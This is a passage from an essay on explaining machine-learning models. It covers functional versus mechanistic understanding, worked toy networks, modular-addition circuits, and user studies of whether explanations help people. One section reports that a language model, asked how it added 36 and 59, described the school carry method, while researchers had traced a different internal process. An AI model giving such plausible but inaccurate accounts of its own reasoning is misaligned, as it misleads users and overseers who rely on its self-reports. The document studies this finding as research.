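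Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation reveals about a model beyond its prediction. They start with all the models that could have produced the prediction and remove those that don't fit the explanation. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining set of models is less complex than the original set, where complexity is measured by how well the models in a set can fit random data. By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are not informative about smooth functions in general, and SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, because a model can match the explanation at one point and still do almost anything elsewhere.

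They conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" without further assurances. This is too strong for a loan applicant. "With one missed payment, we would have approved your loan" is true or false of one application, and the applicant may care only about that one. The result matters more to an auditor, who wants to draw conclusions about applications that the explanation does not cover.

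Günther and colleagues also prove that extra information can make explanations informative. For example, the lender could add to its letter that the score would have been −0.3 with one missed payment, and guarantee that the score never changes by more than 2 for each unit of the debt ratio. The reader could then work out that anyone with one missed payment and a ratio between 0.6 and 0.75 would also get a loan. The lender could instead state a range of applications for which its explanation holds. Someone would still have to verify the guarantee, which may be difficult for a large network.

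### Páez's objection

Páez thinks a purely functional approach is inadequate, no matter how well it works. In his view, anyone who settles for it has accepted the black box and trusts its answers like those of "a reliable oracle".

He worries that a model may have learned patterns that held in past data but will not hold in future. A network trained on borrowers from years of low interest rates may fail when rates rise, and its past accuracy would not reveal this risk. He also denies that changing inputs and watching the output amounts to real counterfactual reasoning, which he thinks requires knowing how the model works. A few trials support only weak generalisations. He argues that if a decision harms someone, nobody can assign blame knowing only the model's past accuracy. He makes an exception for low-stakes uses such as film recommendations, where finding out more isn't worth the effort.

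Páez's solution is an interpretative model, a simpler model that shows how the black box's decisions relate to one another. He thinks people need one to understand even a single decision. He agrees with Mittelstadt and colleagues that such approximations resemble scientific models. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that the field should put more effort into explanations that compare one outcome with another and that people can question in a dialogue, whereas Páez concludes that it should build better interpretative models, because scientists gain real understanding from their own models.

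His point about blame is his weakest, since attributions and counterfactuals provide more than a record of past accuracy. His point about generalising from a few trials is stronger, and fits Günther and colleagues' finding that an explanation of one prediction reveals little about others. A small decision tree that imitates the lender's network would help here. For example, a reader might notice that the tree doesn't use interest rates and expect the network's predictions to get worse when rates change.

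But such a tree usually comes from the network's inputs and outputs, and shows nothing about its layers. The understanding it gives is still functional in Montavon's sense, though it covers many more applicants than a single letter does. It also has the weakness that worries Páez, because a tree fitted to past applications may match the network on the kinds of applicant the lender has already seen but differ from it on new ones. An investigator may have to examine the parts of the network that do the computing to predict how it will treat cases that nobody has thought to test.

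## Mechanistic understanding of how a model computes

Two networks small enough to read show what knowing a model's internal parts adds to knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs.

### Two networks with the same answers

Both networks take two inputs, a and b, which could be the settings of two switches, with 0 for off and 1 for on. Both use ReLU, a common operation in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The difference network computes

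ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a),

and the total network computes

ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1).

Each network has two internal parts, the two ReLU terms in its formula. The table lists their values in order, followed by the output.

| a | b | Difference network: parts | Output | Total network: parts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
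| 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 and 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

When each switch is either on or off, both networks compute whether exactly one is on. An analyst who builds an explanation from those four cases will get the same attributions, counterfactuals and decision tree for both networks. But if the switches are dimmers and someone sets both halfway, one network outputs 0 and the other outputs 1.

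An engineer who has read the formulas can predict this without running either network. The difference network subtracts, so it outputs 0 whenever the two settings are equal, while the total network adds, so it outputs 1 whenever they add up to 1. The analyst could have found the disagreement by trying the halfway setting, but had no reason to try it based on the four cases. The networks already differ internally in those cases. With both switches on, both parts of the difference network are at 0, while those of the total network are at 2 and 1.

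Knowing the parts also helps the engineer predict the effects of changing them. Removing the ReLU(b − a) term from the difference network would make it output 0 when only b is on, and removing the subtracted term from the total network would make it output 2 when both switches are on.

Knowing how a model computes its output does not always help predict that output. The formula 2 × ReLU(a − b) + b − a gives the same result as the difference network for every a and b, but calculates it differently. Either formula therefore predicts the network's output, and only an engineer who has to repair the network needs to know which one it uses.

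Kästner and Crook (2024) give a much larger example in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classifies a picture of an apple as a phone if the apple has a label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook write that ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this mistake. A heatmap that highlights the label shows that it mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it instead of the apple. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond to both images and text. This finding made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes with other labels easy to predict.

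### Understanding a model as a whole

Kästner and Crook use "functional understanding" to mean understanding how a trained system works as a whole, including what its components do and how they together produce its behaviour. Montavon and colleagues use the same phrase for knowledge of a model's behaviour that doesn't include its inner workings. An auditor who has tested a lender's network on thousands of applications but never looked inside could therefore have functional understanding in Montavon's sense but not in Kästner and Crook's. Kästner and Crook want mechanistic understanding of the whole model, and they argue that mechanistic research can supply it.

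They contrast this research with a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers choose a separate explanation method for each audience and situation. They think LIME and counterfactuals work well for particular purposes, such as telling an applicant what to change. But a collection of such explanations doesn't show how the model's structure turns inputs into outputs, or how the model will behave in a new setting. Explanations that cover every input can have the same limitation. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how the average output across all the lender's applicants changes with one feature, but it shows nothing about the network's parts.

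Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, traces the mechanistic approach to philosophers of science who studied how biologists and neuroscientists explain living systems. Two of them, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, describe it as "explaining why by explaining how". Applied to a neural network, the strategy has four steps:

1. **Decompose.** Researchers divide the behaviour into smaller tasks and the network into parts that might perform them. The parts need not be single neurons.
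2. **Locate.** They match each task to a part.
3. **Intervene.** They change or remove a part, or vary the input, and check whether the result is what their account predicts.
4. **Reassemble.** They combine the parts into a complete description or a working copy, and compare it with the original.

Kästner and Crook illustrate the strategy with work by Chris Olah and colleagues on how InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, detects curves. For each neuron in the early layers, the team generated an image that activates it as strongly as possible, then grouped the neurons by what those images showed. They traced the connections of the neurons that responded to curves back to the input. They found that simple edge filters feed into detectors for rough lines, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which combine into curve detectors.

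The neurons might instead have been detecting a few particular curved objects. To rule this out, the team showed them artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the neurons responded to all of them. Finally, one team member set the weights of a new network by hand to carry out the same steps, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is strong evidence that the steps are enough to detect curves. Matching responses alone cannot show that the original network takes those steps, so the team also needed the connections it had traced.

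Each part in a mechanistic account may itself have smaller parts. Rabiza notes that researchers stop at whatever level suits their purpose and rarely gain anything by continuing down to the physics of the chip.

### A definition of mechanistic interpretability

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) limits mechanistic interpretability to explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions. They must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

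*Model-level* explanations concern the network itself, not the software around it. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and other software chooses among the pieces, supplies prompts or runs tools. A model-level explanation accounts for the probabilities and does not rely on the reasoning that the whole system writes out.

*Ontic* explanations refer to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of someone who says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether. An explanation of a network has the same fault if it refers to a part that the network does not contain, even if the explanation helps people predict the output.

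*Causal-mechanistic* explanations describe how each step produces the next, without gaps. For example, a heated metal rod lengthens because its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases their average spacing. The law that all metals expand when heated leaves out this mechanism. Correlations and purposes are also insufficient. "The heart exists to pump blood" states a purpose but doesn't explain how the chambers, valves and muscles move the blood.

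An explanation is *falsifiable* if a test could show it to be false. For example, the claim that the difference network subtracts its inputs would be false if the network ever output anything but 0 for two equal settings.

These conditions do not mention a reader, so a true account that only a few specialists can follow may satisfy all four. They require more of an explanation to be true than a definition that compares only outputs does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's internal values at each layer. Suppose an analyst describes the total network as subtracting one input from the other. This description always gives the right output for switches that are on or off. But when both switches are on, it predicts internal values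 of 0 and 0, while the actual values are 2 and 1.

### Addition on a circle

One of the most complete mechanistic accounts concerns clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because counting starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers from 0 to 112 in this way, returning to 0 after 112. Their main network was a transformer, the design behind most modern language models, with only one layer. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

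The network turns addition into rotation. On the 12-hour clock, 10 corresponds to an angle of 300° and 3 to an angle of 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues found that their network does this as follows:

1. It converts each number into the sine and cosine of an angle. If w is the angle for one unit, the number a becomes sin(wa) and cos(wa).
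2. It combines the two numbers with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). The result represents the angle of the sum.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). This is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer.
4. It repeats these steps with five different values of w and adds up the scores.

With only one value of w, a wrong answer could score almost as high as the correct one, which leaves too little margin for error. For one of the five values, each unit turns the angle by 14/113 of a full circle. An answer that is too high by 8 is then off by 112/113 of a circle, almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. For another value, each unit is 35/113 of a circle, and the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five values counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 in total and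 this wrong one about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues support their account with several kinds of evidence. The numbers that represent the inputs form regular waves. Only six of 56 possible frequencies are present to any significant degree, and the later parts of the network use five of those six. The weights that turn the neurons' outputs into scores consist almost entirely of sines and cosines of these five frequencies, with less than 0.55% left over. In addition, 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency.

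The fourth kind of evidence comes from interventions. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network's errors much larger. Keeping only those frequencies reduced the error measure by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the sines and cosines, the error measure rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 or so that guessing uniformly among the 113 answers would give.

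Knowing the mechanism helps explain how the network learned, though it isn't needed to predict the outputs, because anyone can run the network on all 12,769 pairs. The network soon gets all its training examples right but fails on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it quickly learns to solve nearly all of them, a puzzling pattern that researchers call grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, they could measure the mechanism as it formed. The network memorised its examples until about pass 1,400, then gradually built the circular method until about pass 9,400, while its results on new examples stayed poor. Those results improved only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers, so the ability would have seemed to appear suddenly to someone who watched only the test scores.

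### Another method for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 59, where counting returns to 0 after 58. Some networks used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Others reached 100% accuracy with a different method, the Pizza.

The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but it uses the point halfway between the two numbers being added. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all make 4. The points halfway between 1 and 3 and between 12 and 4 lie towards 2 o'clock, and the point halfway between 10 and 6 lies opposite, towards 8 o'clock. All three are on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line closest to the halfway point.

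The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, the sums 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have different answers, but the halfway point between the numbers in each pair is the centre. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network reduces this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one Pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

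A small difference in design largely determined which method a network learned. The Clock must multiply values from the two inputs, which a transformer's attention weights make possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units calculate easily. As Zhong and colleagues reduced the influence of attention, the networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza.

So an analyst cannot tell which method a network uses from its correct answers alone. The scores behind those answers provide some evidence, because a Pizza network's score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For one such network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. An analyst who can see the scores might detect this difference without examining the network's internals, but would still need a description of both mechanisms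 to interpret it.

Even on this simple task, the two methods don't cover most networks. Among the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only about 34% arranged the numbers in circles, and among those with two to four layers, between 6% and 12% did. Zhong and colleagues left most of the other arrangements unexplained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single, more abstract description of what such networks have in common.

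Two papers from 2026 extend the account to other tasks and kinds of model. Networks can also learn to multiply in clock arithmetic. Earlier researchers found dozens of frequencies at once in these networks but no readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to their tool, which suits addition. Using a tool suited to multiplication, it finds that the network converts multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. For example, in arithmetic that starts again at 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives 2 × 6 = 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 after subtracting 7.

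*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by removing noise. The model's inputs and outputs were pictures that stood for numbers. In the simplest version of the task, with one picture per number, the model also represented the numbers as waves and combined them with the trigonometric identities. Kästner and Crook hope that what researchers learn about one system will transfer to others. This result gives that hope some support, but only for the same small problem.

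### Addition in a language model

The networks in these experiments did only arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does addition problems such as 36 + 59.

In a language model, a single neuron often takes part in many unrelated calculations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a substitute for parts of the network out of units called features, most of which respond to something a person can name. They traced which features influenced one another as the model worked out a sum, then tested their account by suppressing features in the original model.

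Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". The other works out the last digit exactly. It uses a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to "ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95. The same feature was also active in texts that don't look like sums, such as a list of references in which the model had to predict a year.

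When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer, but the researchers had traced a different process. They suggest that the model learned to describe addition from explanations people had written, and separately learned to add by whatever method worked during training. The model's clear and plausible explanation would have misled a user who wanted to know how it reached 95.

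This account is less complete than the one for clock arithmetic. It relies on a substitute model that imitates the original imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Several explanations of one network

Zhong and colleagues found different mechanisms in different networks. A more awkward possibility is that several explanations may fit the same network equally well.

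In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's behaviour has only one mechanistic explanation. They studied networks that had learned simple logical functions, such as "exactly one input is on". The networks were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation and check each against the standards that mechanistic researchers use. They found that several circuits (subsets of a network's parts) reproduced the behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network's causes and effects, and one algorithm could match different groups of internal values.

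The total network shows how this can happen. One analyst says that it counts the switches that are on and subtracts 2 if both are, and finds the count in the first ReLU term. Another says that it works out whether at least one switch is on and whether both are, and outputs the difference. This analyst finds "at least one is on" by subtracting the second ReLU term from the first, which gives 2 − 1 = 1 when both switches are on and 1 − 0 = 1 when only one is. Both accounts are correct at every step when each switch is either on or off.

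An engineer who only wants to repair the network could use either account, as long as both predict the same result for every change. The problem is more serious when two accounts give the same predictions for every test so far but different ones for the next. More kinds of evidence make this less likely, which is one reason to value the four kinds that Nanda and colleagues collected. Extra inputs can also help. For example, when both switches are halfway, it still makes sense to say that the settings total 1, but not that at least one switch is on.

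The finding also challenges Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of faithfulness, which compares an explanation with the model's own idealised explanation, because they argue that each model has only one such explanation. They also think that what counts as a good explanation depends on its intended use and how precise it needs to be, so some rival explanations could describe one mechanism at different levels of detail. This accounts better for two interpretations of the same circuit than for two circuits made of different parts.

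### Do networks have separable parts?

Some philosophers doubt that the field produces mechanistic explanations. In a 2026 conference talk, *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, Stein starts from an older argument that mechanistic explanations don't work for systems with a very complex structure, because such systems are hard to decompose. Neural networks seem to have this kind of structure, so either they are simpler than they appear, or researchers who claim to explain them mechanistically are doing something else. Stein argues that the evidence counts against the first possibility, and that central examples of the research don't give mechanistic explanations.

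Kästner and Crook anticipated part of this objection. They agree that functions rarely belong to single neurons or layers, but they argue that a part can also be a pattern spread over many neurons. They consider decomposability a matter of degree, and think researchers can discover how decomposable a model is only by trying to decompose it.

The clock-arithmetic network is a difficult case for Stein's general claim. Its five frequencies are distinct parts with known roles, and removing them has the effects the account predicts. But a one-layer network trained on a single task is about as easy to divide into parts as a network can be, and nobody has shown that a large language model can be divided as neatly. If it can't, features and circuits may still be useful simplifications that help engineers predict and change its behaviour, but explanations built from them would fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's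 requirement to be ontic.

### Who can follow the account

Most people who receive a prediction could not use any of these explanations directly. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis of a network that only does addition took significant manual work. Kästner and Crook accept that mechanistic research needs technical knowledge, scientific skill, money and time, and that it may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They also see an advantage in the slow pace, because politicians and the public would have more time to respond if developers had to explain a system mechanistically before using it for important decisions.

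An explanation can be easier to understand than to discover. The curve detector in InceptionV1 has more than 50,000 parameters, but the team that studied it could describe its algorithm in a few English sentences. Anyone who can add could follow the two routes to 95. Kästner and Crook expect the same patterns to recur in many places in larger models, so that researchers won't have to examine each of billions of parameters.

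This assumes that people can grasp the concepts a model uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts that nobody could translate into human terms "alien", and say that mechanistic research could fail if such concepts play a large part in a model's behaviour. They also conjecture the opposite, that people can understand everything important in such models, but give no arguments for it. The multiplication networks slightly support this conjecture, since they looked unreadable until someone applied the right mathematics, though that mathematics already existed.

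Even a complete account of a network may leave out something that affected the person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people deal with whole systems, and the model is one part of them. If a lender's software rounds the network's score, or a loan officer overrules it, the cause of a loan refusal may lie outside the network.

Kästner and Crook argue that mechanistic research can benefit people who will never read it. They write that laypeople's trust in a technology often depends on believing that someone understands it deeply. This resembles the argument that publishing a company's accounts protects shareholders who cannot read them. An engineer who finds the parts of a lender's network that respond to postcodes could remove them and check the effect on every later application. An applicant who was refused would benefit from the repair, but would still need someone to explain the refusal.

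## Whether giving people the evidence makes them understand

A lender can send every refused applicant a captioned list of attributions, but only testing can show whether most of them then understand the refusal. Researchers have tested this kind of question by giving people explanations and checking what they could do afterwards. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used small or simulated models of apartment prices, incomes, film reviews, food and loans, so their results may not carry over to explanations of large language models.

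### Four measures of understanding

A researcher could give someone who has read an explanation of the loan model any of these tasks:

- **Predict the output for a new input.** Would the model approve an applicant with three missed payments and a debt ratio of 0.2? It would not, because the score is 0.7. Researchers call this forward simulation.
- **Predict the effect of a change.** The model refused an applicant with two missed payments and a ratio of 0.6. Would it still refuse if the ratio were 0.4? It would, because the score would be 0.2. This is counterfactual simulation.
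- **Spot an error.** The model refuses someone whose two payments went missing because the bank's own system failed. Does the person notice that the refusal is a mistake?
- **Rate their own understanding,** for example from 1 to 7.

The two prediction tasks measure simulatability directly. Spotting errors also takes knowledge of the world, so a loan officer who remembers the system failure can catch the mistake without understanding the model, while a statistician who knows the formula by heart may miss it. Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect, but they measure only how well people think they understand. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, user questionnaires mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust.

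People can predict a model's output correctly without understanding the model. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, points out that if a model usually answers correctly, an explanation can help people predict its answers even when the method that produced the explanation has no information about the model's internals. For example, the explanation could help readers work out the right answer themselves, which would give them evidence about the world and not about the model. The benchmark therefore tests predictions on questions that differ systematically from the examples. For the loan model, a researcher could show people applicants with up to two missed payments, then ask them to predict the model's decisions for applicants with five.

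### Calculating a gain

Suppose 200 people study ten past applications and the model's decisions on them. Half of them also see the attributions for each application. Everyone then predicts the model's decisions on the same 20 new applicants.

| What people studied | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications and decisions | 2,000 | 1,240 | 62% |
| The same, with attributions | 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% |

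The attributions raised simulatability by 8 percentage points. People who saw them beat a coin toss by 20 points, but 12 of those points came from the examples and from common sense about who gets a loan. Without the comparison group, a researcher might credit the attributions with all 20 points.

The choice of new applicants can also let people score well without understanding the model. If the model refused 16 of the 20, someone who always answered "refuse" would score 80%. If the model were usually right, people could do well by guessing who would repay. The researcher can prevent both by choosing equal numbers of correct refusals, mistaken refusals, correct approvals and mistaken approvals.

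The estimate of the gain is more precise when more people take part. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a measured gain of 8 points with 100 people per group would have a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 12 points. With ten people per group, the interval would be about −6 to 22 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

### Showing people the whole formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 3,800 people across four studies. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented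 the model.

If complete and accurate evidence were enough for understanding, people who saw the formula should have predicted the model best.

People who saw a model's two-feature formula for home prices, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, learned it well. In a pilot for a later study, people shown it gave prices close to the model's before they had seen its prediction. But people who saw the eight-feature formula, whose additional coefficients were accurate, predicted the model's output worse than any other group, including people who saw no formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the pattern appeared in both studies that measured it.

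The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high because the formula adds to the price for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who saw only the prediction, even though seeing the formula might be expected to help them notice the error.

The later studies looked for the reason:

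- With all prices divided by ten, to bring them closer to the rest of the country, 750 new participants behaved in the same way.
- When 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they met the model, those who saw the formula corrected the mistake as well as the others did.
- In the last study, half of the 800 participants read a warning that the mix of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning led people to correct the price more, and the formula no longer made a clear difference. Without the warning, it again made people correct the price less.

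Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information. "Overload" seems a strong word for the last study, which used only the two-feature model. The formula may instead have drawn attention to bathrooms and floor area, and away from the strange layout. Either way, people can learn to predict a model's output and still become worse at catching its mistakes.

The participants were laypeople who were paid a fixed amount, so they earned nothing extra for accuracy. They also worked with only one kind of model in one neighbourhood. Professional valuers might have noticed the three bathrooms immediately.

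### Which explanations help people predict a model

Most models have formulas too large to show people, so Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested post hoc explanations and a model with built-in explanations based on comparison with past cases. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000.

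In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the model's output on the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted what the model would do with an altered input, before and after seeing an explanation of its prediction for the original. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that guessing the true answer would not help.

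The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the two tests combined and a 95% margin of error. Before seeing explanations, students answered correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor: a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
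| Prototype: the most similar known case | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary: steps that lead to the opposite prediction | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on census records gave a clear gain. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by test instead, prototypes gave a 9.5-point gain on counterfactual tests but none on forward tests. Combining all four explanations gave students the most evidence but no clear benefit, much like the eight-feature formula.

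One film review shows how a true explanation can fail to help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as its rule. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model's prediction switched to negative. The rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave no information about the altered one. After seeing explanations of various kinds, students answered correctly only 7 times out of 13. They needed to know what the positive rating depended on, but the rule identified only a word that was enough to produce it.

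These numbers are too imprecise to show that the other methods fail. The 39 completed tests were spread over ten combinations of method and data, about four for each, so an effect of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The two clear gains are also less certain than they look. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one would have passed the usual threshold by chance even if no explanation worked. Their baseline was the same students at an earlier stage, so practice could account for some of the improvement. A separate group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown whether it did.

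### Data scientists and their charts

Students and laypeople may be the wrong people to test, since developers build many explanation tools for data scientists. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and a tool that drew charts of the model. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature that anyone can plot.

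The researchers had planted problems of the kind data scientists meet at work. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted chance of a high income rise sharply at that age. Four of the 11 noticed something odd. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under different names. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today.

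People found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, although any expression of doubt counted as finding one. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Some used the charts to justify the oddities. One wrote of the jump at age 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

A follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience suggests why. Only 5.6% could accurately explain what the score on a chart of one prediction represented, and another 16.4% were partly right. More than half did not understand the score at all, and many mistook it for the prediction itself or the true answer. All of them had access to a tutorial, as well as the numbers and a caption, which is what the defender of availability proposed for the lender's letters.

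Kaur and colleagues swapped the feature names for about half of these people, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the false charts were less confident in the model but no less confident in the explanations. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use.

More encouragingly, people who used the additive model's charts answered more questions correctly than people who used SHAP's, and found the work less demanding. The tools explained different models, so the charts may not be the only cause of the difference. People with more machine learning experience also read the charts better and were more reluctant to put the model to use, but Kaur and colleagues looked for these links only after the fact.

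Most participants could probably have done better under other conditions. Those in the survey could not explore the data themselves, and a single session cannot show how people use a tool after months of practice.

### Confidence before and after an exam

If the lender surveyed its applicants, it would want to know whether high ratings mean they understood. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) examined this with a loan model in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. Participants with no technical background played private lenders on an online platform. They saw 16 loan requests, each with the predicted risk of default and shading that showed the SHAP values of seven facts about the borrower. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100.

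Chromik and colleagues asked 40 people in sessions with a moderator and 107 people online how well they understood a machine learning model, then tested them. Participants rated their understanding lower after the test. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and people also show it about helicopters and flush toilets.

SHAP values may encourage the illusion of understanding because they reduce complicated interactions to one number per feature. Someone who sees a bad credit record raise the predicted risk for several borrowers may think they have learned a general rule. But in a random forest, the same record can matter a lot for one borrower and hardly at all for another. People may notice the gap in their understanding only when they have to state the rule or apply it.

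A drop in self-ratings shows that the lender could get different answers from the same applicants by asking at a different time. It doesn't measure how much they understood, since a hard exam can lead even a well-informed person to give a lower self-rating.

The other experiments had mixed results on self-ratings. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate whether each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". Ratings did not reliably predict correct answers. For film reviews, one extra point around the middle of the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so a modest link remains possible. Among Kaur and colleagues' survey participants, confidence rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but the accuracy questions were about reading the charts, such as which feature ranked third. Participants seem to have known whether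 they could read a ranking from a chart, though few could say what the scores meant.

### Predicting the model and deciding with its help

A loan applicant needs to understand a decision that someone else has made, while a loan officer who works with a model has to decide whether to follow it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examines whether testing how well people predict a model's output shows which explanations help with decisions like the officer's.

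Both online experiments used photographs of 24 meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. Some explanations showed four similar meals, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In the other, 102 people decided for themselves whether each meal exceeded the percentage, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendations and explanations.

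| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: preferred by | 37% | 63% |

Nothing in the results of the prediction task suggested that similar meals would help people catch the AI's errors. People preferred the similar meals in that task, but when they had to make decisions, most preferred the ingredient lists, even though the lists left them worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues think that the prediction task forced people to study the explanations, whereas people making decisions could save effort by ignoring them. In a small follow-up, 11 people thought aloud while they made decisions, and 8 preferred the similar meals, possibly because talking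 made them pay more attention.

But the prediction task was a poor test of understanding because participants could see each meal's true fat content. Someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have predicted the AI correctly 75% of the time, more than the 64% that participants achieved. Hase and Bansal balanced their cases to prevent this. The experiment therefore shows that one such test failed to predict performance, but a better test might predict it.

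Explanations helped people decide. Those who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only recommendations and 46% for people without the AI. But the people who saw explanations did no better than they would have by copying the AI every time. The two comparison groups had only 19 and 18 people, although Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments with the same main results.

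*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites earlier work in which an accurate understanding of a model improved the joint performance of people and the model, and other work in which it helped people fix the model's errors.

### Misreadings, and explanations that people can question

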